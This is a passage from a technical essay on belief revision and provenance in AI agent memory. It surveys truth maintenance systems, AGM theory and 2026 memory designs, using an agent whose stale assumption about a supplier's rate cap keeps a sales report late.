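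*Change in View* also seems to excuse the people in the debriefing experiments for keeping their beliefs, but *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) disputes this. Debriefed participants learn outright that their evidence was worthless. Harman's own rule recognises this as a special reason to drop a belief, so they should drop it under either theory. An agent that has lost its sources is worse off, because even if the operator announces that the engineer's remark no longer applies, the agent can't use this to correct its lesson about slow imports unless something connects the lesson to the remark. So even under Harman's rule, a correction won't reach everything it should unless there is some record of reasons.

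The fourth premise is about human memory. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, points out that a computer can easily record what supports each belief. When it deletes a belief, it can follow the links to the beliefs that depended on it and delete those without independent support. Measuring coherence is probably harder. If beliefs are coherent when they support each other well, a program has to calculate how much support one belief gives another through every chain of beliefs between them. This is the network reliability problem, which has no known efficient exact solution in general. Millgram's conclusion is tentative because Harman never defined coherence precisely.

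### Whether a ranking makes reasons unnecessary

In a 1990 paper, which Doyle quotes and answers, Gärdenfors added two objections to recording reasons. He thought the burden of tracking the sources of beliefs far outweighs the benefit, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He also thought an entrenchment ordering already contains much of the same information.

His example is about a man called Oscar. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining ($r$) and that Oscar is wearing his hat ($h$), and then has to give up $r$. Since $r$ is equivalent to $(r \vee h) \wedge (r \vee \neg h)$, it is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of those two parts. The contraction rule keeps $h$ only if $r < (r \vee h)$, so

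$$h \in K \div r \iff (r \vee \neg h) < (r \vee h).$$

If Oscar wears his hat only when it rains, $r \vee \neg h$ is more entrenched than $r \vee h$, and an agent that stops believing it is raining also stops believing that Oscar is wearing his hat. If he wears it whatever the weather, $r \vee h$ is more entrenched, and the agent keeps its belief about the hat. The entrenchment ordering therefore shows whether rain was the reason for the hat.

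Doyle replied that this example relies on a definition of a reason that works only when a belief has a single reason. By that definition, one belief is a reason for another if removing the first also removes the second. But the queue serves both the supplier's cap and the nightly backup. Removing either purpose alone leaves the queue in place, so neither would count as a reason for it.

Gärdenfors gave no figures for the computation required, so Doyle compared the two methods. When each reason simply lists what a belief requires, the time an update takes grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much more slowly. Revising with a fixed entrenchment ordering can take exponential time. If the ordering must also change whenever the reasons do, keeping it current should take roughly as long as updating the reasons directly. Doyle added that reasons are probably more convenient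 for users. An operator can easily explain why the agent needs a queue, but would struggle to rank the queue against everything else in the notes.

He also showed that a foundations theory can imitate Harman's rule if the designer gives each belief the standing reason that nobody has directly challenged it. This would suit an agent's assigned goal, which ought to stay until the user changes it. Goals the agent set for itself could have specific reasons and be dropped when those reasons fail.

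*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Pollock and Gillies still argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that an account based only on beliefs and their logical relations cannot work, because an account must also consider the arguments behind the beliefs. The equivalence is of little use for an ordinary notes file, because the file contains neither reasons nor a ranking that meets the entrenchment conditions.

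### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Doyle had an interest in this argument. In 1979 he had published the best-known program for recording reasons, the truth maintenance system, which works alongside another program that does the actual reasoning. It has three basic elements:

- A node represents a belief, a desire, a rule or anything else the reasoning program uses.
- A justification has the form $(I, O, c)$. The system must accept node $c$ if it accepts every node in the list $I$ and none in the list $O$.
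- A label marks each node as "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't.

A premise has a justification with both lists empty, so the system accepts it unconditionally. The list $O$ makes provisional beliefs possible. For "believe the engineer about the cap unless the supplier's terms show otherwise", the engineer's remark would go in $I$ and the contrary terms in $O$.

A node can be in only if a chain of justifications supports it without going round in a circle. This would prevent some of the false support that builds up in an agent's notes. Suppose the agent's lesson cites the cap and, after a consolidation, its entry for the cap cites the lesson:

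$$(\{\text{cap}\},\{\},\text{lesson}), \qquad (\{\text{lesson}\},\{\},\text{cap}).$$

If neither has any other support, the system labels both of them out.

The lecture slide *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* lists the steps for relabelling nodes after someone adds a justification. Adapted to the withdrawal of a premise, they are:

1. Remove the premise's justification.
2. List the premise and every node that depends on it, directly or through other nodes, and treat their labels as undecided.
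3. Look for a valid, non-circular justification for each node on the list. If there is one, label the node in, and use the result when checking the others.
4. Label the remaining nodes out.

Here is how this would work for the queue. The agent has recorded these justifications:

- The company has a trial account, and an engineer said such accounts have a cap. Therefore the supplier caps the agent's requests.
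- The supplier caps requests. Therefore send at most 100 a minute.
- The supplier caps requests. Therefore use the queue.
- The backup would clash with an unqueued import. Therefore use the queue.

| Node | At first | After the trial account ends | After the backup also moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a trial account | in | out | out |
| The engineer said trial accounts have a cap | in | in | in |
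| The supplier caps the agent's requests | in | out | out |
| Send at most 100 requests a minute | in | out | out |
| The backup would clash with an unqueued import | in | in | out |
| Use the queue | in | in | out |

When the trial account ends, the system has to recheck the cap, the speed limit and the queue. The cap has lost part of its only justification, so it goes out, and so does the speed limit, which depends on it. The queue stays in because of the backup, but the agent can now run it at full speed. Once the backup moves to another time, the queue has no justification left and goes out too.

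The agent drops the speed limit without anyone having to search the notes for it. It also doesn't retract too much, as many of the models that Park and colleagues tested did. The justifications stay on file, so if the company returns to a trial account, restoring that one premise brings back the cap and the speed limit.

The system can't detect any of these changes because it has no information about what its nodes mean, so something else has to withdraw the trial account. The reasoning program also has to identify contradictions. When it does, a second procedure traces the contradiction back to the provisional beliefs behind it and retracts one of those beliefs. If the contradiction rests entirely on premises and ordinary inferences, the system leaves it in place.

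McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, describes a later version by Johan de Kleer that keeps track of assumptions differently. In place of a single label for the current situation, each node has a list of the sets of premises that would be enough to support it. In the example, these are

$$\text{queue: } \{\{\text{trial account},\ \text{remark}\},\ \{\text{backup}\}\}$$

$$\text{speed limit: } \{\{\text{trial account},\ \text{remark}\}\}$$

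A node holds whenever the agent accepts every premise in at least one of its sets. An operator could quickly see which facts the queue depends on. The sets would also expose copies. A summary, a lesson and a to-do item that all came from the engineer's remark would have the same set, so the agent could count them as one piece of evidence. But the number of sets can grow exponentially, along with the time and memory the program needs. A simpler method McAllester describes answers each question in time proportional to the size of the stored constraints, though de Kleer's version can still be faster when the sets stay small.

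### Subtasks that depend on stored assumptions

A truth maintenance system automatically withdraws a belief that the agent derived when its justification no longer holds, but it doesn't require a justification for an assumption. This is a problem for agents that need to remember things, because an assumption can stay in memory after it becomes false. Wray and Laird found this problem in programs that divide a task into subtasks. In one example, a simulated pilot continued a defensive attack with an outdated count of enemy planes, which standard truth maintenance didn't remove because the pilot had stored it as an assumption.

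The same thing happened in a much simpler experimental system, in which an agent built a tower of blocks. When the agent needed to put a block on the table, it found an empty space and recorded that the space was empty. If another block then appeared there, the agent still tried to put its own block in that space.

A programmer could write a rule to remove each assumption when it goes out of date. But the pilots had more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten levels deep, and the programmer would have to foresee every way a change at one level could invalidate an assumption at another. Wray and Laird describe this work as tedious, costly and often incomplete. Instructions in a language model's prompt about when to doubt particular notes would have the same weakness.

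Their own solution, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, gives this responsibility to the agent's architecture, the fixed part of the system that runs the knowledge the programmer supplies. The architecture records which higher-level facts a subtask's assumptions depend on. If one of those facts changes, the architecture removes the whole subtask and everything stored in it, and the agent chooses again using current information. In the pilot's case, the architecture would delete the old count when the enemy plane fled, and the pilot would count again and switch to an offensive attack.

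Wray and Laird report that, in both theoretical analysis and experiments, this was an efficient way to keep an agent's reasoning consistent. Their agents used explicit rules, so the architecture could track which facts had led to each assumption. The method is cruder than Doyle's, because a change to one fact can remove sound conclusions along with bad ones, and the agent then has to work out the sound ones again.

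This crudeness could be an advantage for an agent that writes notes in ordinary language. The agent could put all the notes for a goal in one folder and list at the top the few facts the goal depends on. When one of those facts changed, the agent would set the folder aside and reconsider the goal. It would have far fewer links to write than if it recorded reasons for every line, and so fewer chances to get one wrong.

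### Provenance in current agent memories

Several recent memory systems for language model agents record some provenance, and *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) compares a number of them. The closest to truth maintenance is IMPACT-CYCLE, which stores claims about long videos with a graph of what each claim depends on. Correcting a claim affects only the claims that depend on it. But the system corrects factual claims within a single session, while an agent with a false goal may need to correct lessons from weeks of work. Another system, Kumiho, applies AGM-style belief revision to memories stored as a graph.

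Agents tend to lose the provenance of their notes when they consolidate them. Cui and colleagues note that one system merges similar entries into a single record, which erases which runs contributed to it and under what conditions. Other systems rewrite a rule in place, which makes the evidence collected for the old wording useless. A merged entry needs to keep the sources of everything that went into it, as separate justifications if each was enough by itself. Otherwise the agent might drop the entry when only one of several good reasons had failed.

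Cui and colleagues propose giving each rule an evidence log. After each batch of tasks, a model acting as critic compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules, and the system records whether each rule helped or hurt and under what conditions. The system can retire a rule, but it never erases the rule or its log.

They tested this on forecasts for the shares of five large US technology companies, using 2013 to 2016 for learning and 2017 for the test. With this review process, accumulated experience made the forecasts much better than those made with no memory, but the same experience made them worse when the system lacked the process. This supports keeping evidence with each rule, but the review process includes several other parts, and one year of share prices for five similar companies is a narrow test.

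An evidence log records how well a rule has worked since the agent adopted it, whereas a justification records what the rule depends on. In the sales report example, an agent with only a log might never discover that the cap is false, because it would count every slow import as a success. With a link to the trial account, it would find the problem as soon as someone withdrew that premise. An agent would benefit from both, since a log can help it detect a bad rule even when nobody knows which premise is false.

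### When the model writes the reasons

In Doyle's system, a justification corresponds to an inference that the reasoning program made. A language model has to write its reasons as more text, and they may not be what led it to write the note. Gemini's belief in the TEA, for example, evidently came from its training. If it had recorded a reason for the search, it might well have written "the guard is thirsty". That is true in Pokémon Blue and would have stayed true, so a truth maintenance system would have kept the search going. A model could also produce a new reason every time an old one failed.

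Even so, an inaccurate account of the model's reasoning can be useful if someone can check whether the stated reason supports the goal. A thirsty guard is a reason to look for a drink, but not evidence that this game contains the TEA, so a reviewer who saw only that reason beside the goal would have good grounds to question the goal.

Software can record part of a note's history without asking the model. When the model writes note $n$, the software can list every stored entry in its context at that moment. Call this list $A(n)$, and let $W(n)$ be the entries that the model gives as its reasons and $S(n)$ the stored entries that directly influenced it. Then

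$$S(n) \subseteq A(n),$$

while $W(n)$ may leave out some of $S(n)$ and include entries that made no difference. The automatic list therefore catches every stored influence, although it can't include beliefs from training. It also catches far too much. Once the summary about the cap is in the context, every later note would count as its possible descendant, including notes about unrelated work. An operator who deleted them all would throw away most of the agent's memory. The automatic list is better for finding notes to recheck, and the model's stated reasons can help decide which to check first.

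Mistakes in the links can cause the same failures they are supposed to prevent. If the agent forgets to record the backup as a reason for the queue, the queue will be removed when the trial account ends, which will disrupt the backup. If it records the cap as a premise, with no link to the trial account, the cap will remain after the account ends. If it invents a third reason for the queue, the queue will remain even after both real reasons are gone. A truth maintenance system would act on each of these mistakes without flagging a problem.

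There is little direct evidence on how often models would make such mistakes. Cui and colleagues cite a benchmark called SkillsBench, in which carefully selected sets of instructions raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions that models generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points on average. Those instructions described how to do tasks, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can identify the reasons for a note. It is still a reason to test a model's links before relying on them. One test would be to give a new session only the records that a note cites and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

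### What recording reasons costs

Harman's worry about clutter still applies to an agent's context. If an agent had 1,000 notes with three links each, at ten tokens per link, the links would occupy 30,000 tokens, a fifth of Anthropic's default threshold for compaction. But the model doesn't need to read them all. Ordinary software can keep the links on disk and follow them when a premise changes, which would take very little time for 1,000 notes. The agent also has to keep the records that the links point to, since a link to a deleted chat message is of little use for checking a note.

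Finding out whether a premise is still true usually costs more than following the links. The agent may have to look up the account, repeat a test or ask a person. Doyle and Wellman faced a similar problem with large plans that many people or machines carry out together. They proposed revising part of a plan only when the expected benefit of finding and changing that part makes it worthwhile. For a single premise, a simple version of this rule is to check it when

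$$p \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the premise has become false, $L$ is the loss that a check would then prevent, and $c$ is the cost of checking. If looking up the account takes one minute and a late report wastes an hour of people's time, the check is worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds one in 60.

By the same rule, most notes don't need a full set of reasons. Gärdenfors was probably right that people rarely withdraw the justification for a given belief, and a wrong note about a file's location delays an agent only briefly. But an agent can work on a goal for days, so it makes sense to record the reasons for each goal and for the claims that support it. The agent also needs some way to estimate $p$. The trial account was a safe assumption on 4 March and a poor one a month later, but a link from the queue to "trial account" is the same on both days.

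## Recording confidence and retiring old notes

An agent could store a probability with each entry to track how much it should trust a premise. It could also give each entry a status, such as active or retired, so that it can stop using an outdated note without erasing it. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026, mostly on facts and lessons.

### Keeping rival conclusions

*Belief Memory* proposes that an agent store several answers to the same question. After repeated timeouts, the agent would record both "API X has failed" and "API X is limiting requests", each with its own probability. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because the system scores each answer separately.

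When an observation supports a stored answer, the system combines the answer's current probability $p$ with the strength of the new evidence, $\Delta$:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\big)$$

This rule, called noisy-OR, treats the old and new evidence as two independent chances of being right, so the answer is wrong only if both fail. With $p = 0.7$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the new probability is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. If an observation supports a different answer to the same question, the old answer's probability drops to 0.25, however high it was, and the system keeps the earlier value as history. When the agent looks something up, it sees up to four rival answers with their probabilities.

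This design had the highest average score of the seven methods compared on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. With GPT-4o it scored 42.9 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 39.7 for the next best, a memory framework called Mem0. It also completed 59.9% of simulated household tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival, ReadAgent, and 22.4% for an agent with no memory. The lead over ReadAgent is shaky because the 59.9% came from a store built from 1,500 demonstrations, the best of six sizes tried. With 2,000 demonstrations the score was 53.3%, below ReadAgent's.

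The researchers also removed parts of the design:

| What the agent sees | Household tasks completed | Conversation questions (F1, GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| All stored answers with probabilities | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All stored answers, probabilities hidden | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most likely answer | 28.7% | 22.6 |

On the household tasks, most of the benefit came from seeing the alternatives, but the numbers mattered more on the conversations. The bottom row probably exaggerates the harm of storing single conclusions, because Mem0 also stores them and scored at least 35 on the same conversations with the same model.

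The researchers built the store before the test began, using household demonstrations from expert runs. It never contained the agent's own mistakes, so this benchmark can't show whether probabilities stop an error from reinforcing itself. In a smaller but more relevant test, the researchers found 102 cases in which a false entry ranked high in the store and the correct one was missing from the results, then gave the system a random mixture of valid and misleading observations. The correct answer overtook the false one nearly twice as often as in a store that kept one answer per question. But an agent that had stopped calling API X would never have collected the valid observations that the researchers supplied.

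### Where the probabilities come from

When a language model extracts an entry from a session, it also writes down a number for the strength of evidence, $\Delta$. The extraction prompt asks for a field called "prob" without defining it. *Belief Memory* acknowledges that these numbers are uncalibrated, so entries marked 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

The system also forces the first value for any new entry into the range 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose the model reads the engineer's "might be" and "I think" and sensibly rates the supplier's cap at 0.5. The store will record 0.7, losing some of the doubt it was designed to preserve.

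If a summary, a log and a lesson then each restate the cap, and the model rates each restatement at 0.5, the noisy-OR rule raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.85, 0.925 and finally 0.96. The rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but the published procedure doesn't check for independence. Because the extraction prompt requires every memory to cite lines from the current session, even a restatement gets a new citation.

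Another weakness of noisy-OR is that supporting evidence can only raise a probability. A slow import that finishes without errors is equally likely with or without a cap, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the probability of a cap. Noisy-OR raises that probability if the model assigns the import any strength as support.

A correction may not last either. When the operator writes that there is no cap, the old answer falls to 0.25 and the new one enters at, say, 0.9. Suppose the agent then processes an old log that mentions the cap, again at strength 0.5. The cap climbs back to 0.625, and because the log supports a competing answer, "no cap" falls to 0.25, which leaves the operator's correction ranked below the outdated answer.

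Part of this would be easy to fix in a store that also recorded where each entry came from. The system could count only the strongest statement from each original source $s$:

$$p = 1 - \prod_{s}\Big(1-\max_{i \in s}\Delta_i\Big)$$

The engineer's remark and its three descendants would then count once, and the cap would stay at 0.5.

Noisy-OR does better when repetition is informative, as when people mention a fact on several occasions. On 211 questions about the LoCoMo conversations, it gave the right answer the highest probability 87.7% of the time, whereas ranking answers by a raw count of the evidence was unreliable.

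### Scoring usefulness instead of truth

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, attach a different probability to each memory, namely the chance that it will help with the current task. They represent this with a Beta distribution, which has one parameter for evidence in favour, $\alpha$, and one for evidence against, $\beta$. The expected usefulness is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

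In ordinary Bayesian updating, both parameters could start at 1, and each success or failure would add 1 to the matching parameter. A memory that helped in its only trial would score 2/3, or 67%, and one that helped in 97 trials out of 100 would score 98/102, or 96%. A plain success rate would rank the first memory higher, at 100% compared with 97%.

Their system, BEAM, which they describe as "Bayesian-style", uses a small language model to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the task and the memory instead of keeping this running count. A lesson can therefore score well for one task and badly for another. The system trains this estimator on the results. To choose memories, it draws a random value from each memory's distribution and combines it with the memory's similarity to the task, so little-tested memories are occasionally chosen.

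Several memories may have contributed to a result, so BEAM also runs the task without each one in turn. If $R$ is the result with all the memories (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $R^{-i}$ the result without memory $i$, that memory's contribution is $A_i = R - R^{-i}$. The estimator's training target is

$$y_i = \lambda\,\frac{1+A_i}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R+\bar{R}_i}{2},$$

where $\bar{R}_i$ is the average result of the reruns that kept memory $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

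This could expose the sales report agent's lesson about slow imports. After 10 March, a rerun without the lesson would finish before 6 a.m. and the ordinary run would not, so the lesson's contribution would be −1. But the result has to measure the assigned goal. If "success" only means that the import finished without errors, every version succeeds, the contribution is zero, and the target is $1 - \lambda/2$, which is never below one half. A useless lesson would then look fairly useful because it was present in successful runs. Copies can also hide a lesson's harm. If the agent retrieves two versions of a harmful lesson, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the reruns don't show that either is harmful.

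Xu and colleagues compared BEAM with six alternatives, including no memory, on mathematics, science, philosophy, coding and a set of very hard questions from many fields. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BEAM averaged 53.4%, against 49.5% for the best alternative and 48.2% for no memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 54.6%, against 52.1% and 48.6%. BEAM makes three attempts at each task and picks one, but three rival memory systems still scored lower when given the same number of attempts on the two benchmarks where the researchers checked.

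The gains are modest, and some rest on few questions. On the mathematics problems, the five-point lead with DeepSeek is three problems out of 60. The benchmarks also have fixed answers, so no memory became outdated during the test. Outside a benchmark, the reruns may be impossible, since an agent can't send a customer's invoice again to see whether a note helped.

### Overwriting and retiring

A store can handle a conflicting observation without using probabilities. An append-only store adds the new entry and keeps the old one, leaving the agent to choose between them when it reads. A last-write-wins store replaces the old value with the new one. A store with explicit retirement keeps the old entry but marks it as retired, so ordinary searches skip it.

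Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, compared these in a simulation where an agent picks a tool for each task. Each run had 160 tasks in four equal phases. In the third phase, the correct tool changed without notice. The researchers repeated this with programs that opened real data files, and also tested the stores on a benchmark of stated facts that later statements replace. The table shows the share of correct results, with the first two columns covering only the phase after the reversal:

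| Store | Simulated tools | Real files | Stated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 | not reported |
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.583 |
| Last-write-wins | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.890 |
| Explicit retirement | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

After the reversal, an agent with either of the simpler stores did worse than one with no memory. Last-write-wins removes an outdated value only by overwriting it, and in the tool tests it wrote an entry only after a success. The agent followed the old entry, failed, wrote nothing, and followed the same entry again. On the stated facts, where each new value arrived directly, last-write-wins did as well as explicit retirement.

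The difference in the tool tests therefore came largely from whether failures counted against an entry. Similarly, Gemini failed for hours to find the TEA, and none of those failures counted against the belief that the TEA existed.

In TEPA, each entry has a key, such as the type of task, along with a count of supporting observations, $s$, and of conflicting ones, $f$. The system estimates the entry's validity as

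$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and retires the entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This test alone would be far too slow for an old entry. After 40 successes, it would take 95 failures to bring $q$ below 0.3. So a second test looks only at recent results and retires the entry if fewer than 34% of them were successes, once there are at least three. In the simulation, most errors came in the first few tasks after the reversal, before this had happened.

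Both tests could fail to retire the supplier's cap. The slow import succeeds every night, and if the agent counts each success as support, the entry has 14 supporting observations after two weeks. The operator's message would add one conflict, giving $q = 15/17$, or 0.88, and the recent results would still be good, so the cap would stay active. The system also won't consider a new entry until it has three supporting observations. These thresholds make sense for noisy tool results, but a message from someone who knows the answer should be enough to retire an entry immediately.

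The 0.950 scores are also weak evidence about language models, because fixed rules chose the tools in both tests. The keys were nearly ideal too, and when the researchers corrupted 20% of them, the score in the simulation fell to 0.777. On questions that required combining several facts, explicit retirement scored 0.040, while the append-only store scored 0.080. When users' preferences changed, a version of TEPA that also tested new entries before using them did about as well overall as having no memory.

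Cui and colleagues tested retirement with language models making the decisions. An agent that kept every rule it had written predicted the direction of share prices correctly 46.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for an agent with no rules. Scoring the rules and rewriting them in place raised accuracy to 51.1%. With evidence logs, retirement and guidance on which rules to prefer, accuracy reached 56.5%. The logs also show which observations lowered an entry's confidence and under what conditions, which a drop from 0.85 to 0.55 doesn't show by itself.

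Keeping the retired lesson, along with the reasons it failed, can also stop the agent from inferring it again from the same old runs, because the model that writes new lessons can check it first. But that model must not treat the retired lesson as evidence, since GPT-5.4 wrote worse lessons when it could see its old ones after every update.

### When nothing contradicts the entry

Retirement by key works only if the system detects a conflict, and an invoice for the paid account wouldn't show the supplier's cap. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict in *STALE*. In their example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The user doesn't say they have stopped cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike.

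They built 400 such cases, with up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation around the two relevant remarks. In half, both remarks concern the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one thing affects another. For each case, they asked whether the old belief still held, made a request that assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and made a neutral request whose answer depended on the change.

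Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. The details are more revealing:

| Question | Same thing changed: Gemini | Same thing changed: CUPMem | Related thing changed: Gemini | Related thing changed: CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old belief still hold? | 92% | 91% | 69% | 89% |
| A request that assumes it does | 30% | 78% | 14% | 75% |
| A neutral request | 71% | 32% | 55% | 43% |

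CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype, described below. When asked directly, Gemini usually identified a belief as out of date, but it then followed requests that assumed the belief was still true. Recorded goals resemble those requests. "Next step: build a queue" assumes that the supplier's cap still applies, so an agent could carry it out even if it would answer a direct question about the cap correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and newer models may well do better.

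Most of the existing memory systems scored below 10%, although they ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. The best of them, LightMem, scored 17.8%. It was evidently much better at finding outdated entries than at recognizing that they no longer applied. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the outdated entry among its closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing an update.

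CUPMem makes that decision when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. A model reviews related entries, including those on other topics that the change might affect, and decides for each whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. The last option, which amounts to contraction in belief revision, is useful in cases like the broken leg, which shows that the user isn't cycling but not how they now get to work. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same model without it.

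CUPMem's weak results on neutral requests matter for agents, which have to act on what they know without a prompt to reconsider it. CUPMem also relies on a fixed scheme of topics about a person's life, and a software project would need a different one. Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one example, a user who lived in Portland finds a scorpion in their boot during a dry spell, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that they have moved, though they could be on holiday. Chao and colleagues had experts review every case, but a system that retired entries on evidence like this would sometimes discard true ones.

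### Belief revision over a graph

Kumiho, the graph-based store that applies AGM-style revision, keeps old versions in better order. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes it as a set of items, each with a chain of versions that never change. A movable tag marks the current version. Typed links record that one version replaces, derives from, or depends on another.

Suppose a client prefers warm colours, and the agent has chosen an earth-tone palette that depends on this preference. When the client switches to cool colours, Kumiho creates a new version of the preference, links it to the old one and moves the tag. A search along the dependency links then finds the palette, and the agent reviews it and decides whether to change it. Anyone can still look up the old preference to see what the agent believed last week, and moving the tag back would restore it.

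Park treats the current versions as a belief base and claims to prove five of the six basic AGM postulates for revision: success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality. The sixth, closure, doesn't apply to a finite list. The two supplementary postulates remain open because proving them would require an entrenchment ordering or an equivalent, which Kumiho lacks. Park deliberately rejects the recovery postulate, arguing that adding a belief back shouldn't silently restore everything once stored with it.

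The paper also claims that Kumiho satisfies two postulates for belief bases, relevance and core-retainment, which are meant to stop an agent from giving up beliefs unrelated to the one it is removing. The proof has a gap, because Kumiho removes a belief by withdrawing the whole version that contains it. If one version records both "the supplier caps requests" and "the import starts at midnight", removing the first also removes the second. Core-retainment allows this only if the starting time helps to imply the cap, which it doesn't. Park acknowledges that such a belief doesn't imply the other, but treats their being stored together as a sufficient connection. The postulate doesn't allow that, so the claim holds only if each version contains a single belief.

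Even a flawless proof wouldn't show which of two conflicting entries is true. A store can be consistent whether it records that the supplier has a cap or that it doesn't. The success postulate gives priority to the newest input, which is right when the operator corrects the agent but wrong when the agent consolidates an old log the next day. Kumiho also uses a very simple logic that treats different basic statements as independent. If "the supplier caps requests" and "the supplier accepts any number of requests" belong to separate items, both can be current without breaking the consistency postulate.

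Park considers three ways to rank beliefs and finds fault with each. Ranking by recency favours new beliefs whatever their quality. Ranking by how many conclusions depend on a belief favours well-connected beliefs even if the connections are weak, and the supplier's cap would be very well connected by 20 March. Confidence scores depend on the model that assigns them. Park suggests ranking preferences by recency, facts by supporting sources, and inferences by confidence. This seems sensible, as long as copies don't count as separate sources.

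Kumiho passed all 49 of the paper's tests of the postulates, which shows that the software follows its rules in those cases. It scored 93.3% on LoCoMo-Plus, a harder benchmark of conversational memory, compared with 45.7% for the best published alternative. When the benchmark's creators repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s. These are strong results for recall, and Park attributes them mainly to how Kumiho indexes, summarises and selects memories.

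### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs as their papers describe them:

| Design | Can the entry be doubted? | Can contrary evidence reach it? | Do its consequences go with it? | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only | No | Only as another entry beside it | No | Old text to search and read | Facts, tool choices |
| Last-write-wins | No | Yes, if the agent writes it under the same key | No | Loses the old value | Facts, tool choices |
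| Rival conclusions, *Belief Memory* | Yes, by probability | Yes, but restatements can cancel it | No | Model calls to extract and rate evidence | Facts, lessons |
| Usefulness scores, Xu and colleagues | Yes, but only its usefulness | Only through task results | No | Repeated runs and a trained estimator | Lessons |
| Explicit retirement, Zhou and colleagues | Yes, by counts | Yes, under the same key | No | Reliable keys | Facts, preferences, tool choices |
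| Evidence logs, Cui and colleagues | Yes, by its record | Through task results | No | Model reviews and growing logs | Lessons |
| CUPMem, Chao and colleagues | Yes, including "unknown" | Yes, even if indirect | Partly, through related topics | A model's judgement for each update | Facts about users |
| Kumiho, Park | Only as current or replaced | Yes, within the same item | It finds them for review | Accurate dependency links | Facts, preferences |

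The bookkeeping for retiring notes takes very little compute. In TEPA's largest speed test, with a million updates, every thousand updates took about half a millisecond. Working out what an observation contradicts takes much more compute, because it usually requires a model.

Two designs from late 2026 focus on the consequences of a change, which most designs in the table handle worst. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) builds on CUPMem's approach of making decisions as new information arrives. It then infers from past interactions which entries support others, tests each suspected link by considering what would follow if the supporting entry were gone, and applies the change only along links that pass the test. *PACMI* (2026) uses provenance to trace which entries a change undermines. Each of the 100 cases in its benchmark contains a chain of three memories, in which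 the first supports the second and the third uses the second. Each case also includes a related memory that is still valid, so a system that retires too much loses marks.

None of the designs in the table has been tested on recorded goals. The *PACMI* benchmark comes closest, because the last memory in its chain can be a decision. Goals are harder for most of these methods to handle. "Build a queue" and "the company has a paid account" share no key and don't contradict each other, so a system that looks for direct conflicts would leave both active. A system that records probabilities would have to attach one to a claim behind the goal, such as "the queue helps the report finish before 6 a.m."

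Retiring a goal by mistake can also cause problems, for example if the nightly backup still needed the queue. CUPMem's "unknown" status suggests a safer option. When a premise becomes doubtful, the agent could suspend the goal, leave the existing work in place, and check the premise before doing anything more. For the queue, that would mean looking up the account and trying one fast import.

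## Correcting an agent already in use

On 20 March the operator of the sales report agent finds out that the report is late because the agent still treats the supplier's cap as in force, although the cap ended with the trial account on 10 March. The operator could message the agent or delete the false line from its notes, but the mistake has spread well beyond that line.

### What the correction has to reach

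Suppose the agent has also emailed the sales team to say that the supplier's cap will delay the report, and a second agent, which imports the same supplier's stock levels, has copied the lesson about slow imports into its own notes. The table shows what each quick fix would leave behind:

| Where the mistake is | In the example | If the operator only tells the agent | If the operator only deletes the line |
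|---|---|---|---|
| Live entry | "Supplier's service is limited to 100 requests per minute" | Stays unless the agent edits it | Gone |
| Descendants | The lesson about slow imports, "build a queue" | Stay unless the agent traces them | Stay |
| Trajectories | Logs of slow imports that ran without errors | Stay | Stay |
| Files and messages | The queue's speed limit, the email to the sales team | Stay unless the agent thinks to fix them | Stay |
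| Other agents' copies | The lesson in the second agent's notes | Stays | Stays |

Notes derived from an earlier one can be hard to find because the wording changes. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* describes an agent running Gemini 3.1 that noted some discussion threads to avoid because the agents there were only talking to themselves. When it compressed its memory, it rewrote the note as a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". An operator who searched for the original wording could easily miss the new version.

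The operator should keep the logs, because they accurately record what the agent did, but should add a label to those from 10 March onwards noting that the agent was limiting its own speed. Otherwise, when the agent next consolidates its memory, it may take two weeks of slow, error-free imports as a reason to keep going slowly.

### Telling the agent or deleting the line

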